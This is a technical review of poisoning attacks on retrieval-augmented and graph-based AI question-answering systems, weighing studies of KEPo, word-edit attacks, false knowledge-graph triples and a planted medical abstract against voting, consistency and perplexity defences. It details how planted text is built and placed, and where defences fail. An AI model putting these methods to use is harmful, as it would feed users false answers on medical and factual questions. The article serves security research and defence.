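Global search resists planted texts best because it ranks whole communities by how relevant their summaries are, and one planted text is a small part of what goes into a summary. KEPo's average success rate of 31.7% combines rates a little over 40% on Graph-Story and Graph-Medical with only 10.3% on MuSiQue, where CorruptRAG did just as well. Chen and colleagues ran these tests on Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of Microsoft's software. Nano-GraphRAG's global search selects the top-ranked communities instead of collecting partial answers from all of them, so the figures may not apply to the full product.

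KEPo's lead is smaller on questions that the system could answer before the attack. In GraphRAG's local search, KEPo's average success rate on those questions was 63.1%, compared with 52.1% for CorruptRAG. On Graph-Medical, counting only those questions cut KEPo's lead over CorruptRAG from 29 points to 4, because much of the lead came from questions that the system was already getting wrong.

The comparison with GRAGPoison may also be unfair. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of it and planted one text for each target, whereas the original relies on several texts and on relationships that questions share.

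### How much the story contributes

Chen and colleagues tested KEPo's structure by removing the passages that connect its parts. They ran this test on Graph-Story with LightRAG, and the table compares the results with those they got for the older attacks on the same questions.

| Planted text | Global search | Local search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 28.8% | 36.8% |
| KEPo without either connecting passage | 29.3% | 36.6% |
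| KEPo without the passage from the true fact to the false claim | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| KEPo without the passage from the background to the true fact | 38.7% | 45.4% |
| CorruptRAG | 47.4% | 58.7% |
| Full KEPo | 50.7% | 63.3% |

Without its connecting passages, KEPo did no better than PoisonedRAG. Removing them also shortens the text, and in a separate test on GraphRAG, KEPo's success rate rose quickly with length up to about 100 words and levelled off after about 120. The ablation therefore cannot separate the effect of breaking the story from the effect of using fewer words.

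CorruptRAG came within 3 to 5 points of the full story, though it does little more than call the true answer outdated and the false one current. That claim may account for much of what a longer story achieves. GRAGPoison lost 18.3 points without its date, which fits this explanation.

The story does not have to suit its subject very well either. KEPo succeeded on 70.3% of the Graph-Story questions in GraphRAG's local search, even though new research does not change the facts of an old novel.

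A KEPo text usually doesn't need to rank first in the search results to succeed. On Graph-Medical with LightRAG, the planted text ranked first for only about 5% of questions, but it was in the top ten for 78.2% in global search and 69.1% in local search. The attack's success rates were 42.5% in global search and 57.4% in local search, so it must often have succeeded when genuine material ranked above the planted text.

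Changing the answering model made little difference. Across Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, all released before 2026, the success rate on any one question set varied by less than 5 points within each search mode. The attacker does not need a strong model to write the stories either. With the small open model Qwen3-14B, success rates in LightRAG's local search were only 2 to 3 points lower than with GPT-4o.

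### Linking several false stories

An attacker with several related targets can also connect the false stories to one another. KEPo's multi-target version compares the attacker's chosen answers and pairs the stories whose answers are most similar in meaning. It then finds the best-connected entity in each story, using degree centrality:

C(v) = deg(v) / (N − 1)

Here deg(v) is the number of connections entity v has, and N is the number of entities in the story's graph. An entity connected to every other one scores 1. A language model invents relationships between the central entities of the paired stories, and the attacker plants these as additional text to merge several small false communities into a large one, which the search should rank higher.

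Linking raised the average success rate in GraphRAG only slightly, from 31.7% to 33.1% in global search and from 72.2% to 73.1% in local search. The largest average gain on any system was 1.8 percentage points. In a test on Graph-Story, the success rate rose more slowly after the attacker had linked five texts and dipped slightly at eight, which Chen and colleagues attribute to weaker similarity between the texts. Most of KEPo's effect therefore comes from each story on its own, and an attacker could leave out the links and succeed almost as often.

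Chen and colleagues tried three standard defences: rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out text that contains commands or other suspicious phrases. None lowered KEPo's success rate by more than 0.6 points. This is unsurprising, since KEPo's texts contain no commands and do not depend on the exact wording of the question. Rewording the question lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 points. The KEPo paper does not test a detector based on perplexity, fact conflict or graph linkage.

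### Changing a few words in trusted text

An attacker may be able to make small edits to text that the operator already trusts, such as a Wikipedia article, instead of adding a document. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks of this kind in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. The targeted attack changes the answers to particular questions, and the universal attack damages answers in general.

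The targeted attack looks for the place where an edit will have the most effect. It identifies the entity that the question is about and scores each community that contains it:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the entity's degree, C measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities, and L is the length of the community's summary. The score is higher for communities where the entity is central and the summary is short. The attacker then ranks the passages about the entity and its immediate neighbours by importance in the graph, relevance to the question and emotional tone, and has a language model rewrite the top few.

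Wen and colleagues tested this attack on *The Little Prince* and on Wikipedia's articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble. Its average success rate was 91.3%, compared with 70.4% for PoisonedRAG. The rate was 55.8% with one rewritten passage, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so a single question changes a document's success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points.

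The edits were larger than the title suggests. The smallest was 48 words, and the average ranged from 155 to 334 words. It is also unclear how an attacker would choose the edits, because the threat model gives the attacker no view of the graph but the scoring formula uses measurements of it. Chen and colleagues left this study out of their comparison because they judged that it required full access to the database. An attacker might get around this by building a similar graph from the public text.

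The universal attack requires no such access. A graph-building system has to link "the president", "he" and a surname when they refer to the same person. The attack replaces these words with vaguer ones, so that the system treats one entity as several. Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in a Wikipedia article of about 134,000 words on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 words in *The Little Prince*. GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to these references lowered accuracy only to 85% in both systems.

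For the war article, GraphRAG's graph had 347 entities before the edits and 327 afterwards, but only 28% of the original relationships remained. An operator who checked only the size of the graph would notice little change. The edited text also need not contain any false claims that a detector could find.

### Inserting false relationships directly

Some systems retrieve from an existing knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, which anyone can edit. An attacker can then add a false triple directly, without writing a document for a model to extract it from. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on copies of Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. The attacker in these tests can read the graph and add triples but cannot delete any, must use entities and relations already in the graph, and does not know the correct answers.

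The example question is which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. The genuine chain runs from the film to Manchester, then to Massachusetts, then to the United States. The attacker uses GPT-4 to generate plausible wrong answers, such as the United Kingdom, and a model trained on the graph to generate chains of relations that could answer the question. The attacker then follows one of these chains to its last step and attaches the wrong answer there, which gives the triple (Massachusetts, state of, United Kingdom).

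Zhao and colleagues added at most 20 triples per question to graphs that averaged about 4,200. They scored four systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. These are the results on WebQSP, a standard question set:

| System | No attack | Random false triples | Targeted false triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
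| RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% |

Random falsehoods did almost no harm, which confirms that a false relationship has to lie on a path the system would follow to do harm. Even then, the systems often kept the right answers and added wrong ones. The share of questions for which RoG gave at least one correct answer fell only from 85.9% to 75.6%, while the share of its answers that were correct fell from 74.0% to 34.2%.

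Since these triples skip extraction, the experiment shows more clearly how the search and the language model handle false triples. RoG retrieved false triples leading to the attacker's answers for at least 95% of questions, and SubgraphRAG did so for about 87%, so the search filtered out very few. When such triples were retrieved, the language model's final answer included one of the attacker's answers between 51% and 83% of the time, depending on the system and question set.

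GCR held up best of the systems with high clean scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses one model to propose answers and a separate general-purpose model to choose among them. But using a stronger general-purpose model in RoG did not help much. Its F1 still fell from 61.3% to 37.3% when GPT-4 wrote the final answers.

### One false abstract among 3.8 million papers

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the largest document collection of any of these graph experiments. They asked whether a single machine-written abstract could make a drug look relevant to a disease. The attacker might post the abstract on a preprint server, which publishes papers before peer review. Some graph builders collect text from these servers.

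Yang and colleagues built a graph of drugs, diseases and genes from 3,818,528 papers. Software extracted the relationships, and another program used the whole graph to rank drugs by relevance to each disease. The study measured a drug's position in that ranking rather than a language model's answers, so its results are not directly comparable with the attack success rates above.

The Scorpius attack first chooses a relationship missing from the knowledge graph that would promote the drug without looking too suspicious. The relationship need not link the drug directly to the disease. ChatGPT then writes an abstract, and BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites it. Adding one such abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs.

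Extraction gave limited protection here. When Yang and colleagues replaced the drug and disease in a real abstract with a different pair, each of four extraction methods accepted the false relationship for at least 30% of pairs. The rate stayed above 20% even after they replaced 60% of the words at random, which would make the text unreadable. The software evidently responded more to the two names and a few cues than to the passage's meaning.

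The collection of 3.8 million papers gave less protection than its size might suggest, partly because a drug's rank depends on its own connections. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, presumably because one new link counts for more when a drug has few. Drugs were harder to promote in larger and more varied graphs. Yang and colleagues also found that drugs were harder to promote in a graph built from peer-reviewed papers than in one of the same size built from preprints.

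The researchers also trained a classifier to remove suspicious links before the ranking. The attack gained much less when the classifier was at its strictest setting, but stricter settings also remove more links from the graph. In a separate defence, GPT-4 judged the abstracts and let 78.2% of the false ones through even when it was set to be strict.

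## Formal arguments about what predictability and agreement can reveal

KEPo's dated story did better against graph-based systems than a bare false claim. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that this is because the story makes the claim less surprising. If they are right, a detector that flags surprising text may miss such a document. Other researchers have proved that a system can resist false documents by relying on agreement among the passages it retrieves. Both arguments depend on conditions, several of which an attacker can influence.

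### Conditional perplexity and the bridging story

Chen and colleagues use conditional perplexity to measure how well a new text fits established facts. If a text Y has n tokens and follows a text X, its conditional perplexity is

PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

This is ordinary perplexity, except that the language model is given X first. Chen and colleagues argue that a bare false claim scores high because it contradicts the facts already in the knowledge base.

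Let F be the accepted fact, C the false claim, and B the bridge, the passage that leads from the fact to the claim. In the rectal cancer example, F is that doctors diagnose the disease with MRI and colonoscopy, B reports that recent studies found limits in these methods, and C is the invented report that favours PET scans. An attacker who plants only the claim gets PPL(C | F). One who plants the bridge and then the claim gets

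PPL(B, C | F) = [p(B | F) × p(C | B, F)]^(−1/(b + c))

where b and c are the numbers of tokens in the bridge and the claim. To show that this is lower than PPL(C | F), Chen and colleagues assume that

- the claim is almost certain once the model has read the fact and the bridge, so p(C | B, F) ≈ 1;
- the bridge is more probable after the fact than the bare claim would be, so p(B | F) > p(C | F);
- the bridge and the claim are about equally long, so b ≈ c.

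The result then takes one line:

PPL(B, C | F) ≈ p(B | F)^(−1/2c) < p(C | F)^(−1/2c) < p(C | F)^(−1/c) = PPL(C | F)

The full KEPo text also includes a background story and the accepted fact before this bridge. Chen and colleagues say similar reasoning shows that adding these lowers the perplexity again, but they do not write out the steps. They also report no perplexity measurements, so the argument depends entirely on its assumptions.

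### Whether the assumptions hold

The claim is unlikely to have a probability near 1 after the bridge. KEPo's instructions call for a 40-word claim that cites a source and includes two or three related entities. Even if a model gave each word a probability of 90%, the whole claim would have a probability of 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The published prompt for writing the bridge also supplies the question, the correct answer and a date, but not the false answer. In the rectal cancer example, the bridge mentions PET scans but not the genetic profiling or stool DNA tests in the next sentence.

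Whether the bridge can be more probable than the bare claim depends on what "probable" means. Suppose it means the chance that the events really happened, and the claim has a 1% chance of being true. The chance that the bridge and the claim are both true can't exceed the chance that the claim is true, so it is at most 1%. If the claim is almost certain given the bridge, the bridge has nearly the same probability as the two together, so its probability is also about 1% at most, and the assumptions contradict each other under this meaning of "probable".

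Perplexity uses probability in another sense, as the chance that a model would produce exactly these words next. Logic does not determine whether the bridge or the bare claim is likelier to follow the accepted fact. The bridge may well be likelier here, since texts often continue by remarking that recent studies have found limits in a method. But that is an empirical assumption about particular texts and a particular model, so it would have to be measured.

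The lengths of the bridges and claims matter less. The instructions call for bridges of 20 to 30 words, which makes them shorter than the claims. A shorter bridge is easier to make probable because there are fewer probabilities to multiply, but it dilutes the claim less.

### How averaging lowers perplexity

There is a simpler reason to expect the same result. The surprise of a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/32 carries 5 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Adding predictable text to a surprising claim lowers that average, and therefore the perplexity, even if the claim itself becomes no easier to predict.

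Suppose a false claim has 20 tokens at 5 bits each, for a total surprise of 100 bits and a perplexity of 2⁵, or 32. The attacker then adds a 20-token bridging passage before it, at 2 bits a token, which lowers the claim's own surprise to 3 bits a token.

| Text | Tokens | Total surprise | Bits per token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 20 | 100 bits | 5 | 32 |
| Bridge and claim, if the bridge does not affect the claim | 40 | 140 bits | 3.5 | 11.3 |
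| Bridge and claim, if the claim falls to 3 bits a token | 40 | 100 bits | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the document has exactly the same total surprisal as the bare claim, but its perplexity is about 5.7 instead of 32. The middle row shows that perplexity would have fallen to 11.3 even if the bridge had not made the claim any more predictable.

The last inequality in Chen and colleagues' derivation is this same averaging. It keeps the probability fixed and doubles the number of tokens, which takes the square root of the perplexity, so a perplexity of 32 becomes about 5.7. Their conclusion therefore doesn't require the claim to be almost certain. When the bridge and the claim are the same length, adding the bridge lowers perplexity whenever the total surprise of the two is less than twice that of the claim alone.

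Restating the accepted fact lowers the average bits per token further, because the fact is already in the model's context and a repetition is easy to predict. If the attacker adds 20 such tokens at half a bit each, the document has 110 bits over 60 tokens and a perplexity of about 3.6. KEPo's texts include such a restatement.

A story like KEPo's probably has lower perplexity than a bare claim, but this does not explain why the attack works, since GraphRAG's search never calculates perplexity. The story's links to existing entities and its later date may be enough to explain its success.

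### What a document-wide average can miss

A detector that gives each document one perplexity score averages over text that the attacker controls. A 400-token article at 2 bits a token has a perplexity of 4. If the attacker replaces 20 of those tokens with a false claim at 5 bits each, the average rises to 2.15 bits and the perplexity to about 4.4. Genuine articles could easily differ from one another by more than that.

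Scoring the claim on its own avoids the dilution. The detector could also place the claim directly after the accepted fact, without the bridge, which would restore the score of 32 in the example. It would first have to identify which sentence contains the claim and which fact to compare it with. A true report of something new, such as a real change of chief executive, might also score 32.

A text can have low perplexity conditioned on another text and still contradict it. Suppose the accepted fact is that Quantum Systems bought NeoChip in 2016, and a planted sentence of 20 tokens repeats it with only the year changed, to 2017. If the 19 copied tokens are expected and carry 0.2 bits each, and the wrong year carries 10, the average is 0.69 bits and the perplexity is about 1.6. A true sentence on an unrelated subject, at 5 bits a token, would have a perplexity of 32.

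### Answering from each passage separately

Perplexity can be calculated for a single document, but agreement requires several. In ordinary RAG, a false passage can discredit the others in the prompt, as CorruptRAG's does. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which prevents this by giving the model one passage or small group of passages at a time and then combining the separate answers. A false passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

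For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote over the answers from individual passages. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker controls k′ of them. The planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so k − k′ genuine passages remain. If the top answer among these leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, the attacker cannot change the result, because each planted passage adds only one vote. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

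Votes on open questions are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and asks the model to answer using only the keywords that reach a threshold. For short answers, the default threshold is a fifth of the number of passages that gave an answer, up to a maximum of three. If ten passages gave answers, the threshold is two, so a false name that comes from only one of them is dropped. If only five did, the threshold is one, and the false name is passed to the model.

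Another version works one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately and gives a probability to every possible next token. For each token, the method then adds up its probabilities across the passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, each planted passage can raise a token's total by at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues calculate the guarantee separately for each question. They used 100 questions from each question-answering set, retrieved ten passages per question and assumed an attacker could poison one of them. With two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the answer was guaranteed to stay correct for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The systems may still answer the other questions correctly under a particular attack, but this is not guaranteed. Without an attack, they correctly answered 78% to 81% of multiple-choice questions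 and 53% to 71% of short-answer questions.

The calculation requires genuine passages and the correct answer, so an operator can use it to assess a system beforehand but not to check a live reply. Xiang and colleagues say it can succeed only if useful genuine passages outnumber the malicious ones, and in their tests the guarantee covered no questions once five of the ten passages were poisoned.

### Choosing the largest consistent set

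*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement to decide which documents the language model should read. The system generates a separate answer from each retrieved document and drops any document that yields "I don't know". A second model, trained to detect contradictions between statements, then compares every pair of answers. The system builds a graph in which each document is a node and an edge connects any two documents whose answers contradict each other. It looks for the largest set of documents with no edges among them, known as a maximum independent set, and passes only those documents to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

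When short answers either match or do not, the largest consistent set is the group that gives the most common answer, so ReliabilityRAG selects the same answer as a vote. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) found this in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* when they implemented both defences for short answers.

Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that the system selects exactly the genuine documents if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. The proof assumes that the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, that genuine documents never contradict each other, and that every poisoned document contradicts every genuine one. Real collections often include outdated pages and honest errors, so genuine documents can contradict each other even without an attacker.

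The other guarantee allows mistakes but requires that at most a fifth of the documents be poisoned. Let m be the number of genuine documents. The chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below μ/m, and the chance of missing one between a genuine and a poisoned answer must be below

((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The chance that a poisoned document gets through then shrinks exponentially as the system retrieves more documents.

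With 20 documents, of which 4 are poisoned, and μ = 1/4, the detector must wrongly separate fewer than 1.6% of genuine pairs but may miss up to about 25% of real contradictions. The detector that Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These overall accuracies are not the error rates in the theorem, but they give little reason to expect the detector to wrongly separate fewer than 1.6% of genuine pairs.

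The theorem may be stricter than necessary. Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a 5% chance of a false contradiction and a 20% or 40% chance of a missed one. The selected set almost never contained a poisoned document until more than about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20, were poisoned.

Both the proof and the simulation treat the detector's mistakes as independent, which is doubtful. If eight genuine documents all give the answer "Quantum Systems", the detector makes nearly the same comparison with the false answer eight times, so if it misses the contradiction once, it will probably miss it every time.

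### Five passages, with one poisoned and with three

Suppose a system retrieves five passages to answer the question of who owned NeoChip before its shares were listed, and every genuine passage names Quantum Systems.

If one of the five passages is poisoned and names another firm, the true answer gets four votes and the false answer gets one. The true answer's four-vote lead among the genuine passages is larger than the one vote the attacker can add, so RobustRAG's guarantee holds. In ReliabilityRAG's graph, the poisoned passage has an edge to each of the four genuine ones. The largest set of passages with no edges between them is therefore the four genuine ones, and ReliabilityRAG gives the model only those.

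If three poisoned passages name the same firm, the false answer wins by three votes to two. The two genuine passages give the true answer a lead of two, which is less than the three votes the attacker can add, so the true answer is not guaranteed to win. The graph has six edges, one between each genuine passage and each poisoned one, and the largest set with no edges between its members is the three poisoned passages. Preferring higher-ranked documents makes no difference because the sets are not equally large.

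Even though the contradiction detector makes no mistakes in this case, ReliabilityRAG removes both genuine passages and gives the model only false ones. Ordinary RAG would have shown the model the true answer as well.

Fewer than three poisoned passages may be enough if some of the genuine ones are irrelevant, as they were for most NQ questions in Zhang and colleagues' test. If only two genuine passages answer the question, two poisoned passages produce a tie, and ReliabilityRAG chooses the side that includes the highest-ranked passage.

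### Why a tiny share of the collection can become a majority

The guarantees limit the poisoned share of the retrieved passages, not of the whole knowledge base. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes another provable way to combine passages, reports 2,681,468 texts in the collection for NQ. Three planted passages would be about 0.0001% of that collection, but if all three reach the top five, they are 60% of what the system retrieves.

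A large collection gives little protection, because the planted passages compete only with the few genuine passages close to the question.

Li and colleagues measured this gap using 1,000 NQ questions in each of four runs, planting three passages per question and retrieving five. When they added the planted passages directly to a shortlist of 50 candidates, at least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases and all three did in 52.9%. When they put the passages into the full collection, so that the passages also had to pass the initial search, these rates fell to 76.6% and 19.9%. The initial search therefore offered some protection, but planted passages still made up a majority of the top five for about one question in five.

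Li and colleagues also measured how often agreement-based defences fail under these conditions, and say the failures do not contradict the proofs. A theorem that assumes most retrieved documents are genuine does not apply when most of them are poisoned.

Xiang et al. and Shen et al. defend the assumption that few passages are poisoned by pointing to web search, where an attacker would have to get several sites past a search engine's defences against manipulation. This is reasonable for a major search engine, but much less so for a company's internal files or a wiki, where one person may be able to add several documents and the retriever ranks them only by similarity to the question.

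Retrieving more passages makes a majority harder to achieve, since three planted passages are only 6% of 50. Because checking every subset of 50 documents would take too long, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples instead, with higher-ranked documents more likely to appear, and look for agreement among the answers from different samples. If the poisoned documents hold a share η of the total weight and each sample has s documents, a sample contains no poison with probability

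(1 − η)^s

In their example η is 0.1 and s is 2, so 81% of samples should be clean. With 20 samples, the chance that at least half are clean is at least 97.9%.

This guarantee depends heavily on where the poisoned documents rank. In the experiments with 50 documents, each document has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. Three poisoned documents at the bottom hold about 0.2% of the weight, and the same formula puts the chance of failure below 0.01%. If those three are at the top, they hold about 27% of the weight and only 53% of samples should be clean. The guaranteed chance of success then falls to about 3%, although the real chance would be higher. With a fourth at the top, fewer than half the samples should be clean, and the guarantee no longer applies even though 46 of the 50 documents are genuine.

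## Tests of perplexity as a detector

The case for a perplexity filter comes from attacks that build text one token at a time, because that procedure does nothing to keep the text grammatical. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The vaccine is sane and effective accord to the FAD". A language model would give "sane" a very low probability in that position, and a few such words can noticeably raise the perplexity of a short passage.

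### Garbled text stands out

MIRAGE used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to score documents from its own attack and several older ones on the biomedical collection BioASQ, and reported the logarithm of perplexity. Genuine documents had a median of about 1, while documents from GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to choose tokens, had a median near 5. If these are natural logarithms, the two perplexities are about 2.7 and 148, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold between them. Documents from DIGA, another attack that works on individual tokens, also stood out clearly.

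In these experiments, though, the attacks that stood out most did little harm. The attacker could not see the target retriever, which returned GCG's documents in at most 1.4% of trials on any of the three collections. It returned DIGA's documents in 36% of trials on FinQA and far fewer on the other two, and they almost never changed an answer. Filtering out these documents would have prevented very few wrong answers.

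The results for Corpus Poisoning, an older attack that also relies on gradients, give operators a better reason to filter out garbled text. A judge model ranked the attack's documents among the least fluent, yet the retriever returned them in 66% to 98% of trials, and 38% to 62% of the retrieved documents misled the answering model.

MIRAGE's documents had a median log-perplexity of about 1, the same as the genuine ones. The attack does not explicitly reward low perplexity, but it rewrites genuine documents in their own style, so most of the text should be about as predictable as before.

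### Scores for fluent text

Three studies report AUCs for fluent planted text. Besides Liang and colleagues, who designed GRAGPoison, they are Wu and colleagues' *ADMIT*, which attacks fact-checking systems with passages in the style of news reports, and a study of an attack named DEJA. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, designed DEJA to make a system discuss a question fluently without answering it. (They are a different group from the one that designed CorruptRAG.)

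DEJA's documents open with the question and then describe made-up disagreement among sources. They spread doubt instead of supporting a particular wrong answer, so they don't quite fit the definition of a plausible false document. But they are coherent machine-written prose, which makes them a reasonable test of a filter that flags unnatural wording.

| Planted text | Source of the probabilities | Sample | AUC |
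| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAGPoison, written by GPT-4o | Unclear | Not given | 0.53 |
| GRAGPoison, written by Llama | Unclear | Not given | 0.68 |
| ADMIT | Unclear | 100 planted, 900 clean per dataset | 0.23 |
| DEJA, Natural Questions (NQ) | Llama-2-7B | 275 planted, 495 clean | 0.548 |
| DEJA, HotpotQA | Llama-2-7B | 236 planted, 477 clean | 0.760 |
| DEJA, FiQA (financial questions) | Llama-2-7B | 275 planted, 488 clean | 0.197 |

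An AUC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing. The AUC was higher for text written by Llama, at 0.68, but Liang and colleagues found that catching 80% of that text meant also flagging 60% of the clean text. In a collection of 1,000 clean texts and 10 planted ones, an operator would flag 600 clean texts to find 8 planted ones.

Liang and colleagues had some reason to expect perplexity to work better, since they cite earlier work in which machine-written text had higher perplexity than human writing. They conclude that perplexity becomes less useful as language models write more like people. Two writing models and one attack are weak evidence for a trend, and the DEJA results suggest that the choice of clean text matters at least as much.

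DEJA's lowest and highest AUCs are far apart, although the attack and the scoring model were the same in both cases. The perplexities used to calculate these AUCs help to explain the gap. Standard deviations are in brackets where Zhang and colleagues give them.

| Question set | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, planted | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | 29.0 (101.1) | 12.2 (2.1) | 0.548 |
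| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 (13.9) | 11.4 (1.9) | 0.197 |

The planted text has a mean perplexity between 11 and 13 in all three sets. The perplexity of the clean text varies far more from set to set, so the AUC for detecting planted documents depends largely on the clean documents they are mixed with. A filter tuned on one collection could fail on another, even against the same attack.

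Mean perplexity can also be misleading. On HotpotQA, the planted passage had the higher perplexity in 76% of pairs of one planted and one clean passage (AUC 0.760), even though the clean mean is slightly higher than the planted mean. A few clean passages with very high perplexity could explain this by pulling up the clean mean. Outliers probably raise the clean NQ mean too, since the standard deviation of those passages is more than three times their mean.

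Planted and clean text can also have different perplexity distributions even when the AUC is near 0.5. Suppose every planted passage has a perplexity of 12, while half the clean passages have 8 and the other half 16. The AUC is exactly 0.5, because the planted passage scores higher in half the pairs. But a filter that flags perplexities between 11 and 13 catches every planted passage and no clean ones.

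DEJA's documents cluster tightly in perplexity, so a filter that flags that range might do better than the AUC suggests. But it would also flag every genuine passage in the range, and Zhang and colleagues report substantial overlap on NQ. An attacker who knew about the filter could evade it by writing in a more varied style.

In the DEJA test, Llama-2-7B did the scoring and was also one of the three models that produced the planted documents. A language model usually gives its own output high probability, so Llama-2-7B may have given the planted text a higher probability than another model would. A different scoring model might give different AUCs, although it is hard to say by how much.

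### AUCs below 0.5 and the reversed threshold

The standard filter assumes that planted text has higher perplexity than clean text. On FiQA, the planted passage had the higher perplexity in only 19.7% of pairs, so this assumption was usually wrong. ADMIT's AUC of 0.23 shows the same pattern. At the threshold Wu and colleagues describe, the filter flagged more than 60% of clean passages and fewer than 20% of planted ones, which is worse than choosing passages at random.

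Reversing the rule to flag text with unusually low perplexity would give respectable scores on these tests, but it has serious problems. Reversing a detector turns an AUC of a into 1 − a, so the FiQA result would become 0.803 and the ADMIT result 0.77.

An operator would first need to know whether the filter should flag high or low perplexity. A reversed filter that scores 0.803 on FiQA would score only 0.240 on HotpotQA against the same attack. To choose correctly, the operator would need examples of planted text from a similar collection, written in a similar way to the attacker's, and operators often don't have these.

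Reversing the rule would also penalise good writing. Low perplexity is typical of clear summaries, standard definitions, official statements and widely copied text from the scoring model's training data. If NeoChip published a plain, well-edited history of its ownership, the reversed filter might remove it and keep a rambling forum post about the same events. Zhang and colleagues make this objection and say the rule would penalise the most reliable passages, but they did not measure reliability. An organisation whose staff edit their reports with a language model would probably have many honest documents with low perplexity.

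An adaptive attacker could also evade the reversed filter quite easily, by adding some less common words or writing in a slightly awkward style to raise a fluent passage's perplexity. None of the attackers in these tests tried to keep perplexity above or below a threshold, so the results may overstate how well the filter works.

### The tokeniser problem

The scores for GRAGPoison and ADMIT have a more basic flaw. Both papers name cl100k_base, which is a tokeniser and cannot supply the probabilities that perplexity requires. Liang and colleagues call it the "cl100k_base model" and say they followed PoisonedRAG in using it, while Wu and colleagues correctly call it a tokeniser.

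The researchers could have obtained their scores in at least two ways. They may have run an unnamed language model, in which case the scores are real perplexities but nobody can reproduce them from the description. Or they may have estimated probabilities from token counts, for example from how often each token appears in the passage.

The second method would give a very different quantity. If a passage has n tokens and all of them are different, each has a frequency of 1/n, and the formula for perplexity gives

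((1/n)^n)^(−1/n) = n

This score measures length and repetition, so it cannot distinguish fluent prose from nonsense. A passage of 30 different tokens would score 30 and one of 60 would score 60, whatever their content. Scrambling the words would not change either score, because the token counts would stay the same.

A score based on counts could also produce a low AUC for reasons unrelated to fluency. ADMIT's instructions set a word limit for planted passages. If the clean passages were longer, such a score would usually rank the planted ones lower and push the AUC below 0.5. There is no evidence that Wu and colleagues computed the score this way, but their description does not rule it out.

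PoisonedRAG's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. PoisonedRAG compared its planted texts with all the clean texts in the database and found that perplexity could not separate them. Detection had only a slightly higher AUC for planted texts with words chosen by an algorithm than for those with a plain question. This is surprising because garbled text stood out clearly in the MIRAGE measurements. Part of the difference may arise because each of these PoisonedRAG texts also contains a fluent passage, which dilutes the garbled words, but a score that ignores word order could have the same effect.

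The AUCs of 0.53, 0.68 and 0.23 are therefore too weak as evidence to rank attacks or choose a threshold until someone recalculates them with a named model. This should be possible for GRAGPoison, because Liang and colleagues have published their code and data.

The MIRAGE and DEJA tests used real language models, so the general finding that fluent text escapes the filter does not depend on these figures. But they cover only documents written for plain retrieval systems, so they do not show the perplexity of GRAGPoison's statements or KEPo's dated stories.

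### Comparing parts of the same document

A single score for a whole document lets predictable text hide a surprising part, as the averaging examples showed. RAGuard, a filter for retrieved text, deals with this by scoring chunks. It works in four steps:

1. The system retrieves more passages than usual, so that planted text is likely to make up a smaller share of them.
2. A language model calculates the perplexity of each chunk within a passage, and the filter looks for abnormal differences between chunks.
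3. The filter takes its thresholds from percentiles of the scores instead of using one fixed value for every collection.
4. A separate similarity check looks for passages that are too much alike.

Comparing chunks helps most with text that is partly garbled. Suppose a planted passage begins with 30 tokens chosen by an algorithm, at 9 bits of surprise each, and continues with 30 tokens of smooth false prose at 4 bits each. The average is 6.5 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 91. A genuine chemistry abstract full of rare names might average 6.5 bits throughout and get the same score. Scoring each half separately distinguishes the two, because the planted passage has perplexities of 512 and 16, while the abstract has about 91 in both halves.

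The chunk comparison can detect very little in a false document that is uniformly fluent. If a language model writes the whole document in one style, the chunks should have similar perplexities. Perplexity may well vary more within real articles, since a single page can contain prose, a table of figures and a list of references.

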